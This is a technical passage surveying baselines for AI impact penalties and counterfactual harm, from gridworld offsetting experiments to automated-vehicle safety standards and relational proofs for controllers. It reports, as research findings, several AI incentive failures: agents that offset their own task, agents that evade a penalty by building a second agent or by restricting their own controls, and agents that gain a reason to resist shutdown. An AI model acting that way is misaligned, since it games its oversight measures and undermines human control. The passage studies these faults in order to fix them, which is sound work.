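The inaction baseline can also lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for, a behavior Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In a second environment, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so after rescuing it the agent may be penalized at every step for the vase being intact. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt to break, and it keeps the reward it has already collected.

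A check that counts only losses doesn't penalize a controller for saving a vase, so it gives the controller no incentive to break the vase afterwards. But it doesn't penalize breaking the saved vase either. If the controller rescues the vase and then smashes it, the outcome is no worse than under a reference policy that let it break, so the counterfactual harm measured against inaction from the start is zero.

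Putting the vase back on the belt departs from the stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, because once the vase is off the belt, a noop leaves it there intact.

#### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline includes the effects of the agent's past actions. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. Immediately after the action, the vase is still whole, so a comparison of the two current states shows no breakage. By the time the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent's last action had been a noop.

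Inaction rollouts are meant to fix this. They forecast what happens if the agent takes only noops from some state onward. According to a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the method compares the agent's action followed by k noops with k + 1 noops, for every k. In the vase example, the vase breaks in the first forecast from k = 2 onward and never in the second, so the method penalizes the agent when it puts the vase on the belt.

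Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at one future step, which is simple but misses anything later. Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted average over all future steps:

rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

V₀, V₁ and so on are the values of the successive forecast states, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later states less weight. In this example, a state is worth 1 if the vase is intact or can still be saved, and 0 once it has broken. With γ = 0.99, the forecast for a vase on the belt has a value of 0.01 × (1 + 0.99), or about 0.02, compared with 1 for a vase left alone. The difference of 0.98 appears as soon as the agent acts.

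Rollouts still don't handle tasks that require the agent to start a harmful process and then stop it. Krakovna's post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, gives the example of an agent that must drive from A to B along a straight road. Once it has accelerated, a noop keeps the car at constant speed. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the rollout predicts that the car will hit the pedestrian, so the agent is penalized whether or not it later stops. Once the car is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so running the light adds no further penalty, while braking would probably add one. Under the inaction baseline, the car is still at A and the pedestrian is unhurt, so the agent has an incentive to stop.

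Braking here is a form of offsetting, since it undoes the agent's own acceleration. Whether offsetting is good depends on whether the effect was part of the task's purpose. Saving the vase was the purpose of taking it off the belt, but moving towards the pedestrian was only a means of getting to B. The stepwise baseline can't distinguish these cases because it discourages all offsetting.

*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* describes another loophole, in which an agent builds a second agent to do its work and from then on takes only noops. Its last action then always matches the baseline's, so without rollouts the penalty falls to zero, whatever the second agent does. Rollouts make it possible to penalize the step in which the agent builds the second one. A commenter argues that a designer can choose the penalty so that its size at that step reflects whatever the second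 agent goes on to do. The reply is that this penalty might still be lower than for any safe way of doing the task, because a capable second agent can control the measured quantities very precisely. A software agent that can start background jobs could plausibly use this loophole.

### The gridworld experiments

In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues tested all three baselines in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. They combined each baseline with three ways of measuring distance from it:

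- Unreachability measures how hard it is to get from the current state to the baseline state.
- Relative reachability is the average, over all states, of how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline.
- Attainable utility is the average change in how well the agent could score on a set of other reward functions.

The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. Each training run lasted 10,000 episodes, with random exploration falling to zero over the first 9,000. The results are averages over 20 runs. A perfect model of the environment supplied the outcomes of noops. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best. They scored behaviour with a measure the agent couldn't see, on which 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

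Besides the sushi and vase worlds, they used a world in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. A slightly longer path pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. With discounted relative reachability, in which a state counts as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, the outcomes were:

| Baseline | Leaves the sushi alone | Keeps the vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
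|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | no | yes | yes |
| Inaction | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise inaction | yes | yes | yes |

Each failure in the table is a score of 0. Krakovna and colleagues kept the best β for each penalty, so no other β in their range would have raised these scores. In the sushi and vase worlds, the penalties caused the failures, since an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and 0.98 there. That agent needed a penalty only in the box world, where it scored 0.

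The measure of distance also mattered. Unreachability failed in the box world under every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction makes the baseline state unreachable and so brings the maximum penalty. In the vase world, the inaction baseline worked with undiscounted relative reachability as long as the measure penalized only losses of reachability. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for it and had nothing to offset by putting the vase back. When the measure also penalized gains, the agent always put the vase back.

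These environments are tiny, and Krakovna and colleagues built two of them to expose particular faults, so the results show that the faults can occur, but not how often they would. Krakovna pointed out some artefacts in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. She explained that a penalty for leaving the starting state unreachable avoided interference in the sushi world only because the agent could not reach that state whatever it did. In an early version of the vase world, the agent repeatedly took the vase off the belt and put it back, collecting the reward each time. She changed the layout so that the agent could no longer catch up with the vase, which she called a bit of a hack.

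### A definition of interference

The sushi world is an example of interference, and *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines the term. In the paper, the agent gets an auxiliary reward for remaining able to carry out tasks it might be given later. Breaking a vase lowers this reward because a later task might require the vase. A human eating a sandwich also lowers it, so the agent might take the sandwich away.

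To define the problem, they choose a baseline policy π′, such as doing nothing, and set the task reward to zero so that only the auxiliary reward is left. Let W_π(s₀) be the discounted total of auxiliary reward that a policy π can expect from the initial state s₀. The auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if there is some policy π with

W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀)

An agent with no task should have nothing to gain by departing from the baseline policy.

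The smallest example has two states: x₀ corresponds to the sandwich still being there, and x₁ to its being gone for good. The baseline policy lets the world move from x₀ to x₁, but the agent can keep it in x₀. A later task may require either state, with probability F(0) for x₀ and F(1) for x₁. The agent can reach both states from x₀, but it can't leave x₁. Staying in x₀ therefore earns more unless x₁ is much more likely to be the goal. The agent has an interference incentive exactly when F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1). With γ = 0.99, the incentive disappears only if x₁ is at least 100 times as likely as x₀.

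To fix this, they run an imaginary reference agent alongside the real one. The reference agent starts each later task from the state to which the baseline policy would have led. The real agent earns the reward only when both have reached the goal, so if it needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward is γ^max(n, n′). This cannot exceed γ^n′, which the agent would earn by following the baseline policy. Summing over all steps and tasks shows that no policy earns more than the baseline, so there is no interference incentive.

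The proof covers only deterministic environments. The appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives an example in which a human walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let the vase break on the occasions when the human knocks it over and leave it intact otherwise, so the comparison must be with what would have happened on that occasion, not with an average. The appendix suggests fixing the simulator's random seed, which determines all its random draws. This amounts to holding the exogenous inputs constant, but the appendix notes that it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

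In experiments, agents with an exactly computed future-task reward caused no side effects in any world small enough for the computation. They interfered with the sushi once per episode without the baseline policy and never with it. Agents that approximated the reward with a neural network were less reliable. The baseline policy cut their interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode, but in the hardest world, a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, they still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

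Krakovna's 2018 paper favoured the stepwise baseline, but her later *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* recommends running the baseline policy from the beginning, because of cases like the pedestrian's. The later paper proposes a better task reward to stop the agent from undoing its own task, for instance a reward given at every step on which the vase is intact.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no final state to reward. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline. Krakovna also said in the AXRP interview that she had no good answer to which baseline is right. She suggested restarting the inaction run whenever the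 agent completes a task, but wasn't happy with that either.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead and compares the plan with inaction over the same window. A robot that opens a door to fetch groceries would have a reason to close it on the way out, if both actions fall within the window. It would have no reason to undo something it did years ago, which people may now rely on. However, the comparison leaves out any effects beyond the window.

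### The driver who stops acting

All of this assumes that a noop is harmless, which is not true for a moving car, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2018. At any point on a winding road, the default outcome of a noop is a crash. An agent whose driving spills coffee in the car would receive no penalty for it under the stepwise baseline, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash.

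The same road can produce the opposite error. According to a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, the stepwise baseline with rollouts can penalise the agent repeatedly for turning the wheel to stay on the road, since each turn averts a crash that the baseline contains. A check that counts only losses avoids this error, because averting a crash isn't a loss. But it still has the coffee problem, which is much worse here. If the reference is always about to crash, a controller can scrape parked cars or brake violently for no reason and still do less harm than the reference.

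Choosing inaction from the start helps if the car was parked then, but Lindner and colleagues point out that it doesn't help if the system takes over from a human while the car is moving. The rover's training runs also began with the rover in motion.

Researchers also disagree about what a baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues hold that it should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the system nor its surroundings. The 2020 paper treats it as what happens by default, safe or not, and uses it to filter out events that the agent did not cause. That defence works well for the human eating sushi but badly for a car that the controller itself has accelerated towards a bend, because the crash that would follow a noop is partly the controller's doing. The controller remains responsible for having set the car moving if the baseline is inaction from the start, but not if the baseline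 is stepwise.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a policy that follows the road would be a better reference for the winding road, but they add that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task. Lindner and colleagues say that experts can write a safe reference for a particular machine, though this takes time and isn't always feasible. They regard the general problem as open for tasks that need continuous control.

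### An agent that restricts itself

Stuart Armstrong raises a different objection, that impact penalties can make an agent dynamically inconsistent, or time-inconsistent. Such an agent would give something up now to restrict its own later choices. The objection applies to the starting-state and inaction baselines as well as the stepwise one.

In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the robot could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The robot starts seven squares from the red button, but the direct route to the blue button passes within three squares of the red one. In both the starting-state and inaction baselines, the robot is still seven squares away. If each square of distance multiplies the red button's value by 0.9, the penalty at the closest point is 0.9³ − 0.9⁷, or about 0.25.

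Suppose the robot can lock its own controls so that it can't move south, towards the red button, for the next few turns. If the lock keeps the button at least seven turns away, the robot can walk past it without any extra penalty. The robot would give up some reward to have this lock, even though it was never going to turn south. The penalty was meant to limit the robot's effect on the world, but the lock lowers the penalty without changing that effect.

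In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong traces the problem to the measure of distance. Attainable utility is what the best policy available to the agent could achieve, so removing an available action changes it. If the penalty depends only on the actual and baseline states, and not on what the agent could do from them, it is an ordinary reward function and the incentive to remove actions disappears. He adds that an agent could keep its full list of actions but move into a state where "south" has the same effect as standing still. This is formally consistent but restricts the agent in much the same way. One commenter suggests that if something other than the agent computes the penalty, it could ignore such restrictions.

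This objection applies to checks based on lost options, such as relative reachability, but mostly not to checks that count collisions or injuries. The loss in those checks depends on what happened in the two runs, not on what the controller might have done next.

### What recent work treats as inaction

The stepwise baseline is still used despite these criticisms. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it to train agents to avoid negative side effects, on the grounds that it never penalises one action twice and does not penalise inaction. Both are advantages by the standards of Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, but neither resolves the problem in the pedestrian example.

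For AI agents that use software tools, a null action is easier to specify, because a database usually stays as it is when nobody writes to it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on insuring such agents, compares an action such as a payment or an email with a null action, or with another no-op named in a contract. Under its definition, the action has a side effect if its consequences for designated outside systems differ from those of the no-op and the agent can't reverse them alone within agreed limits of time and cost.

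*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) doesn't use an inaction run. Its benchmark lists the changes an agent may make and counts every other write as collateral damage, even when the agent completes its task. This avoids having to define inaction, but someone has to write the list. The benchmark also can't detect harm from the agent not making a write it should have made, which for a car would include failing to brake.

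## How does the choice of reference change the verdict?

A moving car can "do nothing" in several ways, and each gives a different reference policy. Engineers can also compare a controller with a human driver or an older controller. Among the ten equally likely road conditions, controller A collides in conditions 1 and 2, and controller B in conditions 5 and 6. The reference so far has been a policy that holds course and collides in conditions 1 to 5. An engineer could instead use one of three other references. Full braking collides only in condition 1, a swerve collides in conditions 5 and 6, as B does, and not making the trip avoids a collision in all ten.

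The table gives each controller's counterfactual harm as the share of conditions in which it collides and the reference doesn't. Both controllers collide in 20% of conditions throughout.

| Reference policy | Reference collides in | Harm by A | Harm by B | Comparison of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold course | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 (50%) | 0% | 10% | both pass, by 30 points |
| Brake fully | 1 (10%) | 10% | 20% | both fail, by 10 points |
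| Swerve | 5, 6 (20%) | 20% | 0% | both just pass, level with the reference |
| No trip | none (0%) | 20% | 20% | both fail, by 20 points |

A does less harm than B against the first two references, more against the swerve, and the same amount against no trip. When every collision counts as 1, a controller's harm is its collision rate minus the share of conditions in which it and the reference both collide. A and B have the same collision rate, so their harm differs only when their overlap with the reference differs. A shares both its collisions with the policy that holds course, while B shares one. A shares neither of its collisions with the swerve, while B shares both. A controller therefore scores well if it collides where the reference does, and B's zero against the swerve shows only that the swerve also collides wherever B does.

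In the comparison of averages, the reference affects whether two controllers pass but not how they rank, because both are measured against the same number, the reference's expected loss. A and B therefore tie in every row.

With a reckless reference, even a dangerous controller can pass. If the reference accelerated into the obstacle in all ten conditions, a controller that also collided every time would do no counterfactual harm and would pass the comparison of averages. At the other extreme, the reference is not making the trip at all. Every collision then counts as harm, including those that no driver on that road could have avoided, so the check reverts to the rule "never collide".

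Between the extremes, switching to a reference that fails in all the same conditions and some others can never increase a controller's harm, so anyone who wants a controller to pass has a reason to argue for a worse reference. For example, holding course fails in every condition where full braking fails and in four more. Switching the reference from full braking to holding course reduces the harm of controllers A and B by 10 points each.

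The engineer could also use one controller as the reference for the other. Each collides in two conditions where the other doesn't, so each does 20% harm relative to the other. Under a rule that forbids any counterfactual harm, the engineer must therefore keep whichever controller is already in service.

### Three treatments that beat each other in a circle

Developers update controllers repeatedly, and the obvious reference for a new version is the last approved one. Medical researchers similarly compare a new treatment with the current standard of care. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) show that a series of such comparisons can lead back to the first treatment.

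Their example, which is hypothetical, concerns patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made them ill. Without treatment, a sixth of them develop the active disease and die within a year. Strong antibiotics prevent all these deaths, but they cause nausea and the course is long. Half of the patients don't complete it properly and end up with a strain that resists even strong drugs. Weak antibiotics have no side effects but cure only a sixth of patients, and the rest develop a strain that resists weak drugs. The six possible outcomes have an uncontroversial order, and each one's position serves as its utility:

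| Outcome, from worst to best | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | – | – |
| TB that resists strong antibiotics | 2 | – | 1/2 | – |
| TB that resists weak antibiotics | 3 | – | – | 5/6 |
| Latent TB | 4 | 5/6 | – | – |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | – | 1/2 | – |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | – | – | 1/6 |

All three options have the same expected utility. With no treatment it is (1 + 5 × 4)/6 = 3.5, with strong antibiotics (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, and with weak antibiotics (5 × 3 + 6)/6 = 3.5. By the interventionist definition, which compares averages, no option harms anyone relative to another.

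For counterfactual harm, Sawant and Stensrud count the patients who would have done better on the standard of care. A new treatment replaces the standard if it benefits at least as many patients as it harms. A trial never observes the same patient under two treatments, so it fixes these shares only within a range:

| Switch | Patients who benefit | Patients harmed |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
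| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

All three switches pass, whatever the true values are within these ranges. A hospital that started by treating nobody and made the switches in order would have each one approved and end up treating nobody again.

The circle also appears in a population Sawant and Stensrud describe in which everyone's outcome under every option is known, so the uncertainty in the ranges doesn't cause it. The version below corrects a misprint in the third group that would let weak antibiotics cure half of all patients.

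| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | latent TB (4) | cure with side effects (5) | cure without side effects (6) |
| 1/3 | latent TB (4) | cure with side effects (5) | resists weak drugs (3) |
| 1/3 | latent TB (4) | resists strong drugs (2) | resists weak drugs (3) |
| 1/6 | death (1) | resists strong drugs (2) | resists weak drugs (3) |

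At each switch, two thirds of the patients benefit and one third are harmed. In this population, healthier patients tend to do better under every option. Some researchers assume such a pattern to narrow the ranges, but it doesn't remove the circle. Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from work on nontransitive dice, sets of dice in which each one usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. If the three outcomes were independent, like separate dice rolls, the three switches would benefit 58%, 58% and 69% of patients.

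Suppose the third switch is instead to a useless pill that causes mild headaches. Latent TB with headaches is still better than a drug-resistant strain, so two thirds of patients benefit and the hospital approves the pill. Instead of returning to where they started, all patients end up slightly worse off, even though most of them gained at each step.

A team that releases driving software whenever it beats the previous version in most test scenarios runs the same risk, with outcomes such as near misses, dents and injuries. Comparing expected utilities avoids this risk because each version gets a single score that doesn't depend on its rival. If each new version scores at least as high as the one before it, the latest scores at least as high as the first. In the tuberculosis example, all the expected utilities are 3.5, so nobody would have a reason to switch.

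The circle also can't arise when there are only two outcomes, such as collision and no collision. All benefits and harms are then the same size, so the number of people who benefit minus the number harmed is the difference between the averages.

### Fixing the reference or measuring the size of the harm

One way to prevent the circle is to keep the same reference for every new version. If the reference is no treatment in the four-group population, strong antibiotics harm a third of patients and weak antibiotics two thirds, so the order from least to most harmful is no treatment, strong, weak. This order is consistent, but it depends on the reference. With strong antibiotics as the reference, the order is strong, weak, no treatment. With weak antibiotics, it is weak, no treatment, strong. Each option comes first when it is the reference, because no option harms anyone relative to itself.

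Another way to avoid the circle is to measure how much each patient gains or loses. Sawant and Stensrud attribute the circle to their count giving small benefits the same weight as large ones, so that avoiding death counts no more than avoiding nausea.

The formula of Richens and colleagues doesn't have this fault. In the four-group population, the switch to strong antibiotics takes 2 points from each of a third of the patients and gives each of the others 1 point. Expected harm and expected benefit are both two thirds of a point, and the same is true of the other two switches. They must be equal because of the theorem that benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility, which is zero for every switch.

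A harm-averse version of the rule can't produce cycles either. Suppose a regulator approves a switch only if expected utility rises by at least λ times the expected harm, where λ is the regulator's harm aversion. If version 2 passes against version 1, and version 3 against version 2, then version 3 also passes against version 1. The gain in expected utility from version 1 to version 3 is the sum of the gains at the two steps. The expected harm is at most the sum of the expected harms at the two steps, because in any one case the loss from version 1 to version 3 is at most the loss at the first step plus the loss at the second. Sawant and Stensrud's result is therefore a strong objection to counting winners and losers, but not to Richens and colleagues' formula.

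Giving more weight to each harmed patient helps less. In the four-group population, each switch benefits two patients for every one it harms, so the circle persists unless a harmed patient counts more than twice as much as one who benefits. Above that weight, the rule forbids all three switches.

One remaining weakness of measuring size is that it favours whatever option is already in use. None of the three switches raises expected utility and each does some harm, so a regulator with any harm aversion forbids all three. Three hospitals that started with different options would each keep their own, and each could justify this by using its current option as the reference.

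People may also disagree about the utilities. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 from death to full cure, the expected utility is about 4.2 with no treatment, 6 with strong antibiotics and 5 with weak ones. With utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking reverses, with expected utilities of about 6.7, 5 and 5.8 respectively. Sawant and Stensrud report that any ranking of the three options can be produced by some choice of utilities that keeps the outcomes in the same order. Comparing expected utilities has the same weakness, because it guarantees a consistent ranking only after someone has settled the utilities.

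Harm can accumulate when the reference moves with each update, even if the comparisons don't form a circle. Suppose a regulator tolerates up to 10% harm relative to the previous version, and the first version brakes fully and collides only in condition 1. The next version collides in conditions 1 and 2, as A does, the one after that in 1 to 3, and so on. Each update adds 10% harm and passes. After four updates, the controller collides in conditions 1 to 5, just as the policy that holds course does. A comparison of averages would reject the first update if it allowed no increase, but it would accept all four if it allowed an increase of 10 points each time. Tolerating no harm relative to the previous version prevents this drift, because if no version does worse than its predecessor in any condition, none does worse than the first.

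### The question decides the default

Richens and colleagues treat the default action as an input that the person asking about harm must supply, and they offer no general method for choosing it. Similarly, someone who asks how well a drug works must say whether the comparison is with a placebo or another drug. Often the question implies the default. Someone who asks about the harm done by a negligent medical decision, for example, is comparing it with the standard clinical policy.

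In their examples, treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Suppose a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1 does nothing, and the patient dies. The default is treatment 1, which would have saved this patient with probability 0.6, so the doctor's harm is 0.6. If a passing bystander with no duty of care does nothing and the patient dies, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero, though the bystander's failure to help may still be morally wrong. The harm differs only because the doctor was obliged to treat the patient and the bystander was not.

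An analyst could try to avoid choosing a default by computing the harm against every possible default and keeping the largest figure. Richens and colleagues mention this option but find it undesirable in all their examples. In the ten road conditions, one possible default is to make no trip, which avoids every collision. The largest figure for both controllers is therefore 20%, the same as their collision rate.

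The standard of care is easier to defend than most defaults, because a profession has already agreed on it for other purposes and no manufacturer chose it to suit a product. But it changes as treatments improve, which is how the tuberculosis circle starts. It also presupposes an agreed practice, and human drivers vary far more than a treatment guideline would allow. Richens and colleagues' definition allows for this variation because the default can be random. If 30% of competent drivers would have hit the obstacle in some condition, a controller that hits it there does 0.7 of a collision's harm.

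### The careful and competent driver

Legislators have had to specify which human drivers automated vehicles are compared with. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. Under section 2, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that the country's roads are safer with these vehicles in use than they would be without them. The official text still marks the section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

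The first requirement compares the vehicle with a kind of driver. The second compares it with Britain without the vehicles, including its tired and drunk drivers and the journeys that people would have made by train or not at all. A vehicle can meet one requirement and fail the other. Suppose, for illustration, that careful drivers cause 20 serious injuries per billion miles and drivers as a whole cause 40. A vehicle that causes 30 fails the first requirement, but it makes the roads safer if it replaces ordinary drivers. A vehicle that causes 20 meets the first requirement, but it adds traffic and injuries if most of its passengers would otherwise have taken the train.

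The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026), published in June, contains the draft principles and some history. The Law Commissions, the bodies that advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had put forward three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault
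- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who replied to the Law Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. When Britain's previous government proposed the "competent and careful" standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

The draft adopts "careful and competent" as the minimum. According to the paper, this is stricter than the average driver because the average includes drunk or distracted drivers and skilled drivers who don't always take care. The government decided against a higher standard because nobody had defined one and it expected one to delay the vehicles and their safety benefits. Some respondents considered the chosen level unambitious for machines that never get tired. In terms of the ten road conditions, they wanted a reference closer to full braking than to holding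 course. ITS UK, an association for transport technology, supported the draft in September in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026).

An engineer still can't tell from "careful and competent" what the driver would do when an obstacle appears. The members of the public at government workshops found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more definite reference for automated lane-keeping systems, namely a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

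The British draft defines the reference driver mostly by a list of behaviours, such as obeying traffic law, keeping control of the vehicle and responding to hazards proactively. An assessor can check these before a vehicle goes into service, whereas checking a target such as "x% fewer collisions" would need far more driving data than small British trials can provide. Approval therefore depends largely on fixed rules and much less on comparing outcomes. Ministers make that comparison later, when they report each year on how well the vehicles in service meet the Act's two aims. *Automated vehicles* assumes that a vehicle that behaves like a careful and competent driver will also be as safe as one. This seems plausible for mistakes that human drivers make, but less so for failures peculiar to machines.

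The draft requires comparisons with human drivers to use comparable places and circumstances, and drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a manufacturer couldn't make its vehicle look good by comparing it with all drivers on all roads. The requirement to respond proactively also supports Koopman's view of the Santa Monica collision, in which a careful driver would have adapted to the school traffic before the child appeared. Under another principle, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". This limits how far fewer injuries to passengers can offset more injuries to cyclists, which an average would allow in full.

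### A reference that the manufacturer explains

The UN rules of June 2026, now UN Regulation No. 185 in GlobalAutoRegs' listing (2026), use almost the same words as the British Act. *Automated vehicles* quotes the draft as requiring a system to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". A related draft that a UN working party adopted in January adds an absolute requirement that the system be free from unreasonable safety risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). A system therefore can't pass merely by matching a reference driver who is unreasonably dangerous.

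In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they decide what counts as a competent and careful driver and how they apply that standard. Under the proposal, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), manufacturers could use either a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours, and should allow for national differences. Regulators could use the explanation to challenge a manufacturer's choice. But if they accepted each manufacturer's model without question, the maker of A could choose a driver who holds course and the maker of B one who swerves, and both could truthfully report zero counterfactual harm.

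### The railway rule

European railways have used a comparative test for longer, and its conditions are more precise. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies to technical, operational and organisational changes to a railway. A company that plans a significant change can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The company chooses the method, and the independent assessor may not impose one. The EU Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment* still presents the regulation as the method to follow.

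The regulation calls the system used for comparison a "reference system" and sets four conditions for it:

- Experience in use has already shown that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country concerned.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

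If the new system differs from the reference, the company must show that the new system is at least as safe, or else add safety measures.

These requirements would exclude the two extreme references for the ten road conditions, holding course and making no trip. Holding course fails half the time, so it is very unlikely to have an acceptable safety level. Making no trip takes nobody anywhere, so it is not a system with similar functions. Full braking and the swerve might qualify, but the choice between them would still reverse the ranking of A and B.

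The words "would still qualify for approval" also prevent a company from defending a new system by comparing it to an old one that nobody would approve today. But the comparison then can't be the whole standard, because someone must already have decided, without comparing systems, what level of safety is acceptable.

The European Commission also included a safeguard against gradual drift. A company may skip the full assessment for a change it judges insignificant, but it must make that judgement by considering the change together with all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it also judged insignificant. In the example of the controller that got worse by one road condition per update, the company would have to judge the second update together with the first, so it could not skip the assessment just because each update was small.

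## How can two controllers be compared in a single proof?

Engineers can compare two controllers in a single proof by building one larger system that contains both, then proving an ordinary property of that system. They combine the controllers because most verification tools analyse one program at a time, and "no worse than the reference" is a relational property, meaning a requirement on two or more runs taken together. The proof can cover every scenario that the model allows, whereas even thousands of tests can't rule out a failure in a scenario nobody tried.

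### Two copies of the same car

The construction is simplest for a deterministic system, in which the starting state, the controller and the exogenous inputs settle the whole run. It has five steps:

1. Model the plant, with every exogenous input as an explicit variable.
2. Make a second copy of the plant and rename all its variables, so that neither copy can affect the other.
3. Attach the controller to the first copy and the reference to the second.
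4. Start both copies in the same state and feed them the same exogenous inputs.
5. Prove that the first copy's loss never exceeds the second's, whatever the starting state and the inputs.

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Its state consists of the gap d to the obstacle, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. Each step lasts one second:

new d = d − v

new v = max(0, v − f) if the car is braking, and v otherwise

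Here f, the exogenous input, is the speed that braking removes in that second. It depends on the road surface and can change from one second to the next. The controller brakes whenever the gap is below 40 metres, and the reference brakes whenever it is below 30. The loss is 1 if the gap ever falls to zero or less, and 0 otherwise.

On a slippery road where f is always 3, with a starting gap of 50 metres and a speed of 12, the two copies run as follows:

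| Time (s) | Controller: gap | Controller: speed | Reference: gap | Reference: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
| 1 | 38 | 12 | 38 | 12 |
| 2 | 26 | 9 | 26 | 12 |
| 3 | 17 | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The controller's car stops 8 metres short, and the reference's car hits the obstacle. To cover every road surface and every starting state, we need a relational invariant: a condition linking the two states that holds at the start and that every step preserves. The obvious candidate is that the controller's car is at least as far from the obstacle as the reference's car and no faster:

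d_C ≥ d_R and v_C ≤ v_R

If this always holds, the controller's car can hit the obstacle only if the reference's car does too. But some steps break it. Suppose the controller's gap is 45 metres, the reference's gap is 25, and both cars are doing 10 m/s. The condition holds at first, but only the reference brakes, so a second later the controller's car is faster.

That pair of states can't arise from a common start. The two cars behave identically until the gap drops below 40 metres, and from then on the controller is always braking. But a proof that looks at one step at a time has no access to this history unless the invariant includes it. The following version does:

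either both cars are in the same state, or d_C < 40, d_C ≥ d_R and v_C ≤ v_R

Every step preserves it. If both cars are in the same state with a gap of 40 metres or more, neither brakes, so they stay in the same state. In every other case the controller's gap is below 40 metres, so the controller brakes and its speed falls by f (or to zero). The reference's speed falls by the same amount or not at all, so the controller's car is still no faster. The controller's car also travelled no farther than the reference's during the step, so it is still at least as far from the obstacle. Its gap can't grow, so it stays below 40 metres.

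The proof assumes only that braking doesn't speed a car up and that both cars meet the same f in the same second. It doesn't use the value of f, the starting gap or the starting speed. Proving that the controller never hits the obstacle would require much more, such as a minimum for f and a maximum starting speed. *A Complete Axiomatization of Quantified Differential Dynamic Logic for Distributed Hybrid Systems* (2012) describes a similar case in which every car on a road starts in a different place and only brakes. The cars can still crash, and attempting the proof shows what condition on their initial speeds and distances would prevent it.

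### A counterexample is a pair of runs

If we swap the roles and try to prove that the reference is no worse than the controller, the proof must fail, because the table above is a counterexample. It shows a starting state, a sequence of values for f, and two runs. Only the reference's run ends in a collision.

A counterexample has to include both runs. If f is always 2, for example, the controller's car hits the obstacle a second after the reference's car does. A tool that checked only the controller's run would report a failure, but the comparative requirement allows this collision because the reference's car crashes too.

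A pair of runs is also easier to diagnose than a single failing run. The two runs in the table are identical for the first second, then diverge because one car brakes at 38 metres and the other doesn't. An engineer looking for the cause of the collision can start with that difference.

### From secrets to controllers

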